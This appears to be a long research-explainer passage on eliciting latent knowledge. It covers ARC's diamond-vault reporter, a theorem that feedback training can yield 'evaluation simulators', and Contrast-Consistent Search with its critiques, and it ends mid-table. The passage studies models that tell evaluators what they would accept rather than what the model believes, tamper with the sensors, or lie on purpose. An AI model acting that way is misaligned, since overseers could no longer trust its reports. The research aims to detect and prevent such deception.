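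Most of these counterexamples require that simulating a person be easier than translating a very large predictor. This is plausible for a language model, since a model that has learned to predict what people write already has much of what a human simulator needs. Which is easier in real networks is an empirical question that the thought experiments cannot settle. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. A later reviewer of the report, commenting on ARC's announcement of it, still considered the problem open. A 2026 Anthropic paper on automating safety research lists it among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

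### Matching the model's concepts to human ones

The translator's dictionary assumes that the predictor's variables correspond to human ones in some way. Christiano and his co-authors call finding this correspondence ontology identification, an ontology being the set of things and categories someone uses to describe the world. They expect mismatches to be less tidy than a predictor representing atoms where people think of solid objects. For example, an AI might forecast elections from abstract patterns in how ideas spread, without ever representing what an individual voter wants. They worry most about internal structures that people would not recognise as concepts at all.

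ARC limits itself to straightforward questions, so a reporter would not have to explain such structures. If a thief steals the diamond with unheard-of technology, the reporter only has to say that it is gone.

Even "Is this the chair I sat on a minute ago?" might seem hard to answer for a predictor that represents the world as constantly changing fields. Christiano and his co-authors want it to answer "yes" if the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. If someone has swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, "yes" would hide the important fact that it looks familiar for an unusual reason. People can care about this difference without a theory of what makes a chair the same chair.

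In their view, such answers could be enough for safety. If people can find out whether they are really safe or only appear so on camera, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. This hopeful argument assumes that AI systems can keep people safe in the meantime.

In the discussion of ARC's report, Charlie Steiner doubted that plain facts are as independent of people as this suggests, because what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how humans model the world. An AI that searches hard for favourable answers may find the cases where the human model fails. He accepted the approach for judgements that people are basically competent to make, but not as a working assumption about every judgement of interest. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, doubted that a question could have a clear answer if no observation could reveal it. ARC replied that it is easy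 to construct a world in which there is a clear fact about whether the diamond stayed in the room but people have no way to discover it. Such examples are enough to reject a proposed method, but they do not show that the questions people will most want to ask are equally clear.

Derek Shiller's *Two challenges for ELK* (2022) argues that a predictor's beliefs can be hard to tell from its other representations. A predictor that compares plans must represent a stolen diamond whenever it considers a plan that fails, and it may also represent what the owner will think. A reporter could translate one of these representations perfectly and still misreport what the predictor expects to happen.

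### When correct feedback rewards honesty

Setting aside the mismatch of concepts lets Friedl and colleagues ask precisely what feedback can achieve. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and for utilities, which measure how well the agent does. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing a decision based on what it observes.

Suppose an AI reports whether the sun is shining at an unstaffed weather station. Sunshine, Y, affects the temperature. The AI observes the temperature and other readings and gives an answer, D. In a causal diagram, arrows run from Y to the readings and from the readings to D. The utility, U, depends on D and on whatever the developers use to judge the answer. If they have a light sensor at the station, they can observe Y and reward the AI for matching it. Without a sensor, Y is latent for them, and they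 can base the reward only on what they do observe, such as the temperature.

With the sensor, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. Suppose the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6 and rain and fog 0.2 each. If a correct answer earns one point, then

$$\text{expected reward for answering } y = P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y \mid \text{readings})$$

The AI does best by answering "sunshine", which is what it believes most likely, even if the day turns out foggy.

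The paper also gives conditions under which an honest agent will always be right. The agent's observations must be enough to settle the answer, and the agent must be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, written δ, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Under some technical conditions, an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that an agent whose regret stays small when its environment changes must have learned a nearly correct causal model of that environment. If y* is the true answer, then for some constant c and small δ,

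$$P_{\text{agent}}(Y=y^{*} \mid \text{observations}) \geq 1 - c\,\delta$$

Once cδ falls below one half, the agent's best guess is the truth, so an honest answer is true. One of the conditions is that the agent's answer affects nothing except its own reward. A weather report fits this condition better than a warning that leads a bank's customers to withdraw their money.

Everything so far depends on judges getting the answers right. Random mistakes may do little harm, because the agent cannot predict them and may still do best by telling the truth. But predictable mistakes can reward the agent for answers it believes are false. Suppose the developers have no light sensor and assume that every warm afternoon is sunny, while the AI has learned that a warm wind from the south usually brings cloud. On a warm afternoon with a south wind, the AI believes it is cloudy but earns the reward by answering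 "sunny". Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that gets the most training reward gives the evaluator's answer in those cases instead of its own.

### The impossibility theorem

Developers could avoid this by training only on questions they judge correctly. The impossibility theorem deals with that case. Its agents are robustly capable, which means that they follow a policy with the highest possible reward in every training situation. Let E be the evaluator's best guess about Y. The proof compares two goals that an agent might have:

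$$U_{\text{truth}} = 1 \text{ if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$U_{\text{verdict}} = 1 \text{ if } D = E, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same answers get the highest score under both goals, so an agent that pursues U_verdict does as well as any other on the training questions. In a situation outside training where the evaluator would be wrong, the agent that pursues U_truth gives the right answer, but the agent that pursues U_verdict repeats the evaluator's mistake. A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents with equally good records may produce either of them, so it cannot guarantee an honest one.

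Friedl and colleagues call the agent that pursues U_verdict an evaluation simulator. It generalizes ARC's human simulator, because the evaluator could also be a program or a panel of people with AI assistants. ARC had argued from examples that better judges would not solve the problem. The theorem implies the same for any judge who is wrong on some question outside the training set.

Economists have known for decades how to get people to reveal private information. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the object is worth to them. This does not solve ELK, because it works only if the auctioneer hands over the object every time. Developers want a model that answers honestly when someone asks it, even when no reward depends on the answer.

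### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not establish how often training produces an evaluation simulator. The proof would be the same whether the risk were one in a million or close to certain. Similar reasoning applies to almost any learning from examples. No set of photographs can guarantee that a network has learned to recognise cats rather than some other feature that all the cat photographs happen to share, yet image classifiers often work well on new photographs.

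Honest reporting is still a harder case than recognizing cats, because human judgement produced the labels. The competing rule, which predicts human judgement, therefore fits the labels by construction, and it fits better than the truth wherever the judges make mistakes. That is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that training might produce a human simulator. Experiments on easy and hard questions can measure how often models go beyond their supervisors' judgement, at least where someone knows the answers.

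The indifference condition also narrows the result. Friedl and colleagues describe the theorem in their abstract as covering feedback-based strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour, but the formal statement covers only strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that training might produce any of them as far as the developers know. Gradient descent has tendencies, however, and may, for example, find some solutions much more easily than others. If developers could show that these tendencies rule out evaluation simulators, the theorem would not apply, even if all their feedback concerned behaviour. ARC's penalties were attempts to create such a tendency, and its counterexamples show how hard it is to prove that one always favours honesty.

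The theorem also doesn't apply when the evaluator never errs. If a program can correctly check every proof a model produces, agreeing with the program is the same as being right. Developers have no such evaluator for questions that people can't check. Real models also aren't robustly capable in the paper's sense, since they make mistakes even on training questions. An imperfect model might fail to learn its judges' errors and so be more honest than the theorem's agents, or it might learn a rule that is neither honest nor a close match to the judges' answers.

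### What inspecting the model could add

The theorem does not rule out methods that inspect a model's internals, which can use information that behaviour does not provide. But access alone does not solve the problem. The SmartVault reporter can read everything the predictor computes and may still learn to simulate people, because human labels determine which reporter training selects. A probe fitted to human labels has the same weakness, since it might read from the activations either what is true or what a person would say.

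To avoid the limit set by the theorem, developers have to select a reporter partly by how it gets its answers. The penalties on computation time and downstream variables do this, so refuting them takes separate counterexamples. Contrast-Consistent Search, an empirical attempt at ELK, uses no labels and selects a probe by whether its answers are logically consistent. ARC's argument about consistency checks suggests one way this could fail, since a person's mistaken beliefs about the diamond may also be consistent.

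Friedl and colleagues suggest using tools that interpret a model's internals to provide feedback during training. If such a tool could reliably show what a model believes, developers could reward honesty directly, even without knowing whether the belief was true. If the tool were unreliable, the model might instead learn to produce whatever internal patterns the tool classifies as honest.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself moved towards studying models' internals. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) returns to the diamond in the vault and tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays there from those in which tampering makes it appear to. The method looks for unusual mechanisms inside the model. If the usual explanation for a diamond on camera is that a diamond is there, a prediction that comes about in some other way is suspect, even if people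 cannot describe how it came about. This would avoid the need for a complete dictionary, but researchers would have to explain why a network predicts what it does. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's new executive director makes finding such explanations the main task for the following six months and calls the plan an ambitious bet.

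## Contrast-Consistent Search: answers read from activations without labels

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without human labels, because a probe selected using them might predict the labeller's answers rather than the truth. If a statement is true, its negation is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), searches a model's activations for a feature that follows this rule. They expected few features other than truth to follow it.

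A label-free method is applied in the same way to questions people can answer and questions they can't, so Burns thought its success on the first kind could be meaningful evidence about its performance on the second. The strength of that evidence depends on why the method succeeds.

### Building the probe

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions and access to the model's activations. It then works in five steps.

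1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. One of the two must be true, but the researcher need not know which.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts, using their own average.
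4. Put the results through a linear probe, which turns each one into a number between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the probe's weights θ and offset b to make a loss as small as possible over all the questions.

With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the two averages, steps 3 and 4 amount to

$$p(x^{+})=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot(\phi(x^{+})-\mu^{+})+b\big),\qquad p(x^{-})=\sigma\big(\theta\cdot(\phi(x^{-})-\mu^{-})+b\big)$$

The subtraction matters because the two texts differ in their endings, "Yes" or "No", as well as in whether they are true. Without it, a probe could give every "Yes" text a 1 and every "No" text a 0. Its scores would be perfectly consistent and confident but contain no information about which answer is true. After the subtraction, the weighted sum inside σ has the same average, b, over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts, so it can't be positive for all of the first group and negative for all of the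 second.

### The two losses

The loss has two parts. The consistency loss penalises a probe when its probabilities for a statement and its negation do not add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[p(x^{+})-(1-p(x^{-}))\big]^2$$

The confidence loss penalises it for leaving both statements possible:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{p(x^{+}),\,p(x^{-})\}^2$$

Suppose the probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" version 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The method needs both losses, as other pairs of scores show.

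| Probe's scores | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejecting both answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certain of "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could reduce the consistency loss to zero by answering 0.5 to everything, or the confidence loss to zero by calling every statement false, but neither strategy gives a low sum of the two losses.

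The two scores give two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). CCS averages them:

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\big[p(x^{+})+(1-p(x^{-}))\big]=\tfrac12(0.9+0.8)=0.85$$

The answer is "Yes" if this average is above 0.5, which happens whenever p(x⁺) is larger than p(x⁻). A probe can therefore answer correctly even when its two probabilities are inconsistent. For example, if it assigns 0.95 to "Yes" and 0.90 to "No", both statements are rated as likely true, but the average is 0.525, so the answer is still "Yes".

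### Which side is true

The loss does not determine whether high numbers mean "true" or "false". If we replace every probability p with 1 − p, the scores in the example become 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes to "No". Both losses are now 0.01, so their sum is slightly lower than before. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups with opposite truth values but does not identify which group is true.

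Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each probe's answers on the test questions both as given and reversed, then keeping the higher accuracy. A probe that got 30 per cent right would count as getting 70 per cent right. This choice uses only one bit of information from the correct answers, but it means that the method as scored is not entirely label-free and that no score can fall below 50 per cent.

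In an appendix, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* describes a way to identify the true group without labels. Suppose "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" land in different groups. One of them must be false, so the statement that joins them with "and" is false, and the group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model can handle such combined statements, and the paper does not test it. A few questions with known answers would also identify the true group, as long as the same group stays the true one when the questions become harder.

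### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested six models released between 2019 and 2021, all much weaker than current ones. GPT-J predicts the next token, as chatbots do. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned to fill in missing words. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 encode the whole input, then generate an answer from it.

The questions came from ten existing datasets with known answers. Some ask whether a review is positive or negative, or what a news article is about. Others ask whether one sentence implies another, which ending fits a story, or how to do a practical task. Each dataset supplied 1,000 examples (500 from the smallest), with an equal number of each answer. The probe was fitted on 60 per cent of the examples and tested on the rest, and each task was phrased in about nine ways. Each probe was fitted ten times from random starting points, and the version with the lowest loss was kept, a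 choice that requires no labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with probes trained on labels, which served as a ceiling, and with the model's own answers, using a threshold shifted so that each of the two possible answers came up half the time.

| Model | Own answers, calibrated (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
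| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. CCS was far less accurate than T0's own answers and about two points less accurate than RoBERTa's.

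The average gain of four points depends heavily on T5, where CCS did almost 13 points better than the model's answers. Across the other four models, the gain averages less than two points. Burns and colleagues put the standard error from their sample of questions at no more than 0.8 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the overall gain. But that standard error doesn't measure how much the gain would vary with other models, and five models is a small sample.

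CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Across different phrasings of a task, the accuracy of the models' own answers had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, compared with 3.2 for CCS. This is useful on questions nobody can check, since the asker can't tell which wording gets the best answers.

### Whether the probe only repeats the model's answers

A model's activations produce its output, so a probe might only detect what the model is about to say. An asker would then learn nothing from the probe beyond the model's answer. Burns and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence against this possibility.

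"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" first tested CCS on a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. The model was given product reviews with no words missing and the label "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text, and its activations were read at the end. There is little reason to expect the output at that position to express an opinion about the review, and answers built from it were right 71.6 per cent of the time. CCS was right 93.7 per cent of the time. This was a single, easy dataset, but the probe clearly found something that the output did not convey.

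In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS worked better in the middle of the network than at the last layer. This is more evidence that CCS does not merely recover the model's output, because if it did, it should work best at the last layer.

They also fitted a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, to see whether it had learned something specific to a task. A probe fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. It worked even where the answers were "Yes" and "No" instead of "positive" and "negative". For each new dataset they subtracted that dataset's own averages, so the transfer required a batch of unlabelled questions from the new task. The result suggests that CCS finds something common to these tasks. But people can do all of these tasks, so the result does not show that a probe would transfer from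 easy questions to ones beyond human ability.

The test closest to the method's purpose used the prefix of wrongly answered questions that cut UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The answers in it were absurd, such as that telescopes work by sending out beams from the eye, or that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. With the same prefix, the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model's activations seem to still hold the right answer when its output follows the absurd examples.

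But in a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had much the same effect. UnifiedQA may therefore have done worse because the prompt was unlike anything in its training, rather than because it was copying falsehoods. They did find some signs of imitation. On film reviews, the model's most likely outputs were "positive" and "negative" without a prefix, but many were numbers when the prefix contained absurd answers, several of which were also numbers. But a model that answers a question about a film with a number is confused, which is different from knowing the answer and saying the opposite.

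The result also depended on which activations CCS read. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. CCS stayed accurate when it read the encoder's activations. When it read the decoder's, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, a drop similar to that of the model's own answers. On DeBERTa, the prefix lowered CCS's accuracy by about three points and that of the model's own answers by less than one. The test therefore shows that a probe can stay accurate when something disrupts the model's output, at least when the probe reads UnifiedQA's encoder.

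### What the search for consistency adds

CCS is appealing because it uses logic, but Burns and colleagues also tried simpler methods that make no explicit use of it. These start from the same pairs, subtract the activations of one text from those of the other, and look for a pattern in the differences. One finds the direction in which the differences vary most, known as the top principal component, and separates the questions by which side of zero they fall on. Another looks for a direction that splits the differences into two tight clusters. The two methods averaged 70.1 and 70.2 per cent, about one point below CCS.

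An early reviewer concluded that the pairs do most of the work and the new loss very little. Since the two texts in a pair are almost identical apart from their truth, subtracting one from the other leaves a difference in which truth should stand out, and many standard methods can then find it. But the simpler methods also reward consistency indirectly. Let u and v be the scores of x⁺ and x⁻ along some direction, each with an average of zero. The variance of their difference is

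$$\text{Var}(u-v)=E[u^2]+E[v^2]-2E[uv]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the variance when u and v have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The small gap between the methods therefore shows that the exact form of the loss matters little. It does not show that consistency is irrelevant. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) report similar evidence in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. Their different loss yields almost the same probe as CCS at one setting and, tentatively, a more accurate one at another.

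Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the loss separately on Llama-2-7b, a newer model that predicts the next token. They used five datasets on which CCS worked well, with accuracies of 87 to 100 per cent. Accuracy was still 81 to 100 per cent with the confidence loss alone, but fell to 60 to 70 per cent with the consistency loss alone. The confidence loss was meant only to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, but accuracy did not recover when they left it out and blocked that solution by other means.

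Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can look consistent whatever the statements mean. If the activations hardly vary along some direction, every statement scores close to 0.5 there, so the scores in each pair add up to about 1. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. They argue for relative consistency, meaning that the scores of the two texts should almost cancel out, leaving a sum that is small compared with the scores themselves. They turned this into a problem with an exact solution, which gives about the same accuracy as CCS without depending on a random starting point.

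These findings weaken the case that success on ordinary questions will carry over to questions people can't check. If logical consistency were enough to pick out truth, CCS might work wherever a model keeps track of truth, however hard the question. But if CCS depends on truth being one of the most prominent differences between the two texts, it may fail when something else is more prominent. Even on ordinary questions, it sometimes failed. Schouten and Bloem got 54 per cent accuracy, close to chance, on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, and 59 per cent on one about cause and effect. They attribute such failures to pairs of texts that differ in more than one way. On questions without known answers, people could not measure accuracy to detect such a failure.

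### Early doubts about the gain

The first reviewers welcomed the idea but thought the results were modest. One pointed out that 71 per cent accuracy means a 29 per cent error rate, which is far too high for a question such as whether an AI system is dangerous. He also suspected that the models' own answers would have improved if the prompt had told them to act as an advanced AI that answers factual questions correctly. In that case, some of the method's four-point gain would be due to a weak baseline.

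Another early commenter was not impressed that CCS could match the model's output, because he expected activations to contain something close to what the model is about to say. He thought comparing CCS with the labelled probe was more informative. CCS closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between the model's calibrated answers and that probe, though he added that this is hard to interpret because labels may also teach a probe the task. Burns replied that he had been surprised that CCS could compete with the output without any labels.

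In March 2023 Fabien Roger re-ran the experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90 per cent accurate. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. On some easy datasets these averaged 75 per cent accuracy, partly because the scoring rule reverses the answers of any probe that is usually wrong. Chance performance for CCS is therefore higher than 50 per cent, and Roger advised researchers to use random probes as their baseline. Burns agreed, but noted that an improvement from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the errors to a fifth. He also took the success of random probes as a sign that truth is easy to find in these activations.

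Roger also confirmed one of the stronger claims, that a single CCS probe fitted to all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each. But it was not the only such probe. He fitted one, then another that could use no part of the first one's direction, and repeated this until he had 20. On UnifiedQA the second was 91 per cent accurate, against 92 for the first, and accuracy declined only slightly over all 20. If these probes disagreed on hard questions, an asker would have 20 candidates for what the model believes and no obvious way to choose. Burns suspected that the probes were the same in practice, because many different planes can separate two groups of points that are far apart. But their accuracy on questions with known answers cannot show whether they agree on questions without known answers, which is the important point.

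Roger also measured the loss on questions he had not used to fit the probe. Assigning every statement a probability of 0.4, whatever the question, gives a loss of 0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2, and the fitted probes sometimes did worse. They often called both answers to a question true, or both false, but still gave the right one the higher score. The paper's illustration of the method looked much cleaner because it used the training questions. Burns acknowledged that the paper should have said so, but he considered the distinction between training and new questions minor for a label-free method, since people can always add the questions they care about to the training set. Still, these probes were accurate on new questions without being very consistent on them, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a probe will call one answer true and the other false.

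CCS was most fragile on GPT-J, the model most like a modern chatbot. When Roger added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, accuracy at the last layer sometimes dropped sharply, though a probe trained with labels still worked. Reading the activations eight layers earlier helped. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer of such a model mainly holds the information needed to predict the next token, which after a distracting remark may have little to do with whether the previous statement was true.

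CCS also got hidden help from its balanced datasets. Burns and colleagues made each answer correct equally often, which requires knowing the answers. Suppose that "Yes" is correct nine times in ten, and that truth adds 1 to some activation while falsehood subtracts 1. The average over the "Yes" texts is then 0.8. CCS subtracts this average, which leaves the true "Yes" texts with only 0.2 of their original signal. Other researchers later found that CCS does worse on unbalanced sets of questions. People who cannot answer a set of questions can balance it only by guessing how often the answer is "Yes".

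### What Burns said the work does not show

In his December 2022 account of the research, Burns wrote that the paper does not show that CCS can recover knowledge beyond what humans have, because people already knew the answers to all the questions. The paper also does not confirm his prediction that future models will represent the truth of a statement in a simple way when no human knows whether it is true.

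The paper also does not show that CCS can detect active deception. None of the six models was trying to mislead anyone, and Burns and colleagues knew of no test for this. They suggested using a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to each other. Such a model might learn to lie convincingly while its activations still encoded that it was lying. They thought CCS might need changes to find the truth there instead of the model's stated answer.

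Burns claimed that researchers can sort statements into true and false with surprisingly high accuracy from activations alone, even in some cases where the model's output is unreliable. Before the experiments, he had not been sure that doing better than chance was possible. He presented CCS as a prototype that still occasionally gave random results.

Even a perfected version of CCS would need a model that can work out whether a statement is true and does so while reading the text. Burns and colleagues write that it is unclear when this happens. If CCS fails on a question with a known answer, researchers can train a probe on labelled examples to check whether the activations contained the information. CCS will still return "Yes" or "No" on a question without a known answer, but researchers will have no labels for this check.

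Burns also wrote that the paper does not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He proposed ways to do this in more capable models, but nobody could have tested them with the paper's models and questions.

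## What label-free probes can find instead of knowledge

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) requires a statement and its negation to have opposite truth values. A model's own beliefs may meet this requirement, but so may its representation of what other people believe. Burns thought researchers would be able to distinguish the two in more capable models. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised the more basic objection that CCS and similar methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, whether or not it is related to knowledge.

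### Burns's plan for more capable models

Burns hoped CCS would carry over to questions beyond human level, but he noted that a far more capable model might represent both what a person would call true and what the model itself treats as true. A probe could find the first, and would then behave like ARC's human simulator.

His plan for separating the two had four parts.

1. On a typical question, a model represents only a few truth-like features. Working out whether a statement is true, and whether people would accept it, helps a model predict text. Working out whether Bill Gates in particular would accept it rarely helps, unless the prompt mentions him.
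2. Researchers can list these features. They fit one CCS probe, look for another that has a low loss but is uncorrelated with it, and carry on until they find no more.
3. One feature on the list is what the model itself believes.
4. Researchers can identify that feature without labels.

Burns usually imagined that the last step would take one to three bits of information, enough to pick one of two to eight candidates. Ten bits, enough for 1,024 candidates, did not seem very different to him.

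He suggested distinguishing the model's belief from what a human would say by using questions that only the model could answer. The feature for what a human would say should give probabilities near 0.5, because people don't know the answers, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

But people often hold confident opinions about things they don't know. Doctors had firm views on the causes of fever long before anyone knew about bacteria, and a good prediction of their answers would have been just as firm, so the test works only on questions where people know they don't know the answer.

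Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, would say. The misaligned AI could be as knowledgeable and confident as the model itself. Researchers who had found one feature for the model's own beliefs and another for the misaligned AI's answers, without knowing which was which, could still see where the two disagreed. Those would be the cases where the misaligned AI lies. Burns supposed that researchers could make the model simulate a character that lies deliberately, which would leave signs of lying in the activations behind its answers. Those activations should then predict the disagreements better than the activations behind the honest answers. He described this as a very rough sketch and expected some of his hypotheses to be wrong.

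A commenter on his post thought that the lack of labels mattered less than how simply a model represents truth. If a single direction in the activations encodes truth, reading it off is much simpler than calculating an answer that merely looks true, and a probe trained with labels should find it too. He gave better than even odds that this would hold for some time after models pass human level. He was less sure why a model that understood something people don't would represent claims about it so simply. Later theorems and experiments suggest a further difficulty, which is that a model can represent something else just as simply as truth.

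### Any pattern of answers can have a perfect score

The first theorem that Farquhar and colleagues prove concerns an arbitrary yes-or-no feature of questions. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" text the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h. Substituting these into the two CCS losses gives

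$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=[h-h]^2=0$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The confidence loss is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's final answer is the average

$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\big[h+(1-(1-h))\big]=h$$

The probe therefore answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "No" to the others, and it has the lowest possible loss. For 20 questions there are 2²⁰ patterns of answers, more than a million, and a probe with zero loss exists for each. Only two of those patterns, the correct answers and their exact reversal, sort the questions by truth.

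Real probes' scores only approach 0 and 1, so a second theorem covers probes with any scores. For any probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe that gives that pattern and has exactly the same loss. The new probe keeps both of the original's scores on questions where the original already gives the desired answer, and replaces each score p with 1 − p on the others.

In the earlier example, changing the scores from 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 lowered the total loss slightly, because the original confidence loss favours low scores. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a corrected confidence loss, which measures how far each score is from the nearer of 0 and 1, then squares the smaller distance. This gives 0.1² = 0.01 both before and after the change.

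The theorems do not show that training finds such probes, or even that they can be linear. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the activations, which may contain nothing that varies with the number of letters in a question. The feature a probe picks up depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure. But the theorems do show that a low CCS loss is no evidence that a probe has found knowledge rather than some other feature in the activations.

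### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice on three models: T5 (11 billion parameters), which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), which predicts the next token. They compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), one of the simpler methods Burns and colleagues had tried, and with k-means, which sorts the differences between paired texts into two clusters. They ran each method 50 times from random starting points and reported every run, not just the one with the lowest loss.

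The first experiment added a random word to film reviews. Each text ended with the claim that the review was positive or negative, followed by "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance, when it was added. PCA and k-means now mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and many CCS runs did so with 100 per cent accuracy.

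This result is stranger than it looks because both texts in a pair ended with the same word. If "Banana" added the same amount to the activations of both texts, subtracting one from the other would remove it. The activations must therefore have encoded some combination of the word and the claim before it. Few people would expect a model to represent such a combination, let alone more prominently than whether the review was favourable.

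Another experiment replaced "Banana" with something more likely to appear in real questions, a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review came the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then the claim to be judged, which began "I think it is". On Chinchilla and T5, the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's after a single mention of her view. T5-FLAN-XXL was more robust, but the result was much the same when the prompt repeated her view several times.

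In a third experiment, the prompt implied Alice's answer without stating it. Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a passage after reading three worked examples, in which Alice answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies. The prompt explained that she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "company". On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, though these probes did well on other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate on companies, and all the methods stayed accurate on T5-FLAN-XXL.

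The Alice experiments leave some doubt about whether the probes missed the truth. The text in the third experiment ends with a claim about what Alice says, not about the topic of the passage. If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, a sentence that reports her wrong answer is true. Similarly, "I think it is positive" may be true if the speaker copies Alice, whatever the review says. A probe that followed Alice could therefore be tracking whether the sentence was true. Anyone who wanted to know the topic would still get a wrong answer, and they would not notice if nobody could check it.

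Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the feature in the film-review experiment might represent Alice's opinion, or might only register whether two words in the text match. For example, the words match if Alice thinks the review is positive and the final claim is that it is positive. The results fit both explanations, so they show that the methods can miss the review's sentiment, but not that the methods found a simulated person's belief.

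The last prompt experiment compared three prompts, without added distractions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. One prompt was plain, one asked for literal, careful answers free of popular myths, and one attributed those same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both careful prompts gave better accuracy than the plain one, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less consistent on the other two models, and T5 mostly stayed at chance.

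Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. That seems too strong, since a model may work out whether a statement is true only when the prompt gives it a reason to, as Burns expected. But someone with a question beyond human knowledge would still have to choose a prompt, and the researchers could identify Chinchilla's best prompt only because they had the answers.

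### Why clustering does nearly as well

CCS can follow a random word because its confidence loss rewards large differences. In an invented example, the activations contain two features, the added word and the truth of the answer, and each separates the two texts in a pair symmetrically around zero. The word feature puts them at +3 and −3, or the reverse, while the truth feature puts them at +1 and −1. Two CCS probes read one feature each, with a weight of 1 and no offset. The calculation uses the original CCS losses.

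| Feature the probe reads | Score of the higher text | Score of the lower text | CCS loss | Variance of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 36 |
| Truth | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.072 | 4 |

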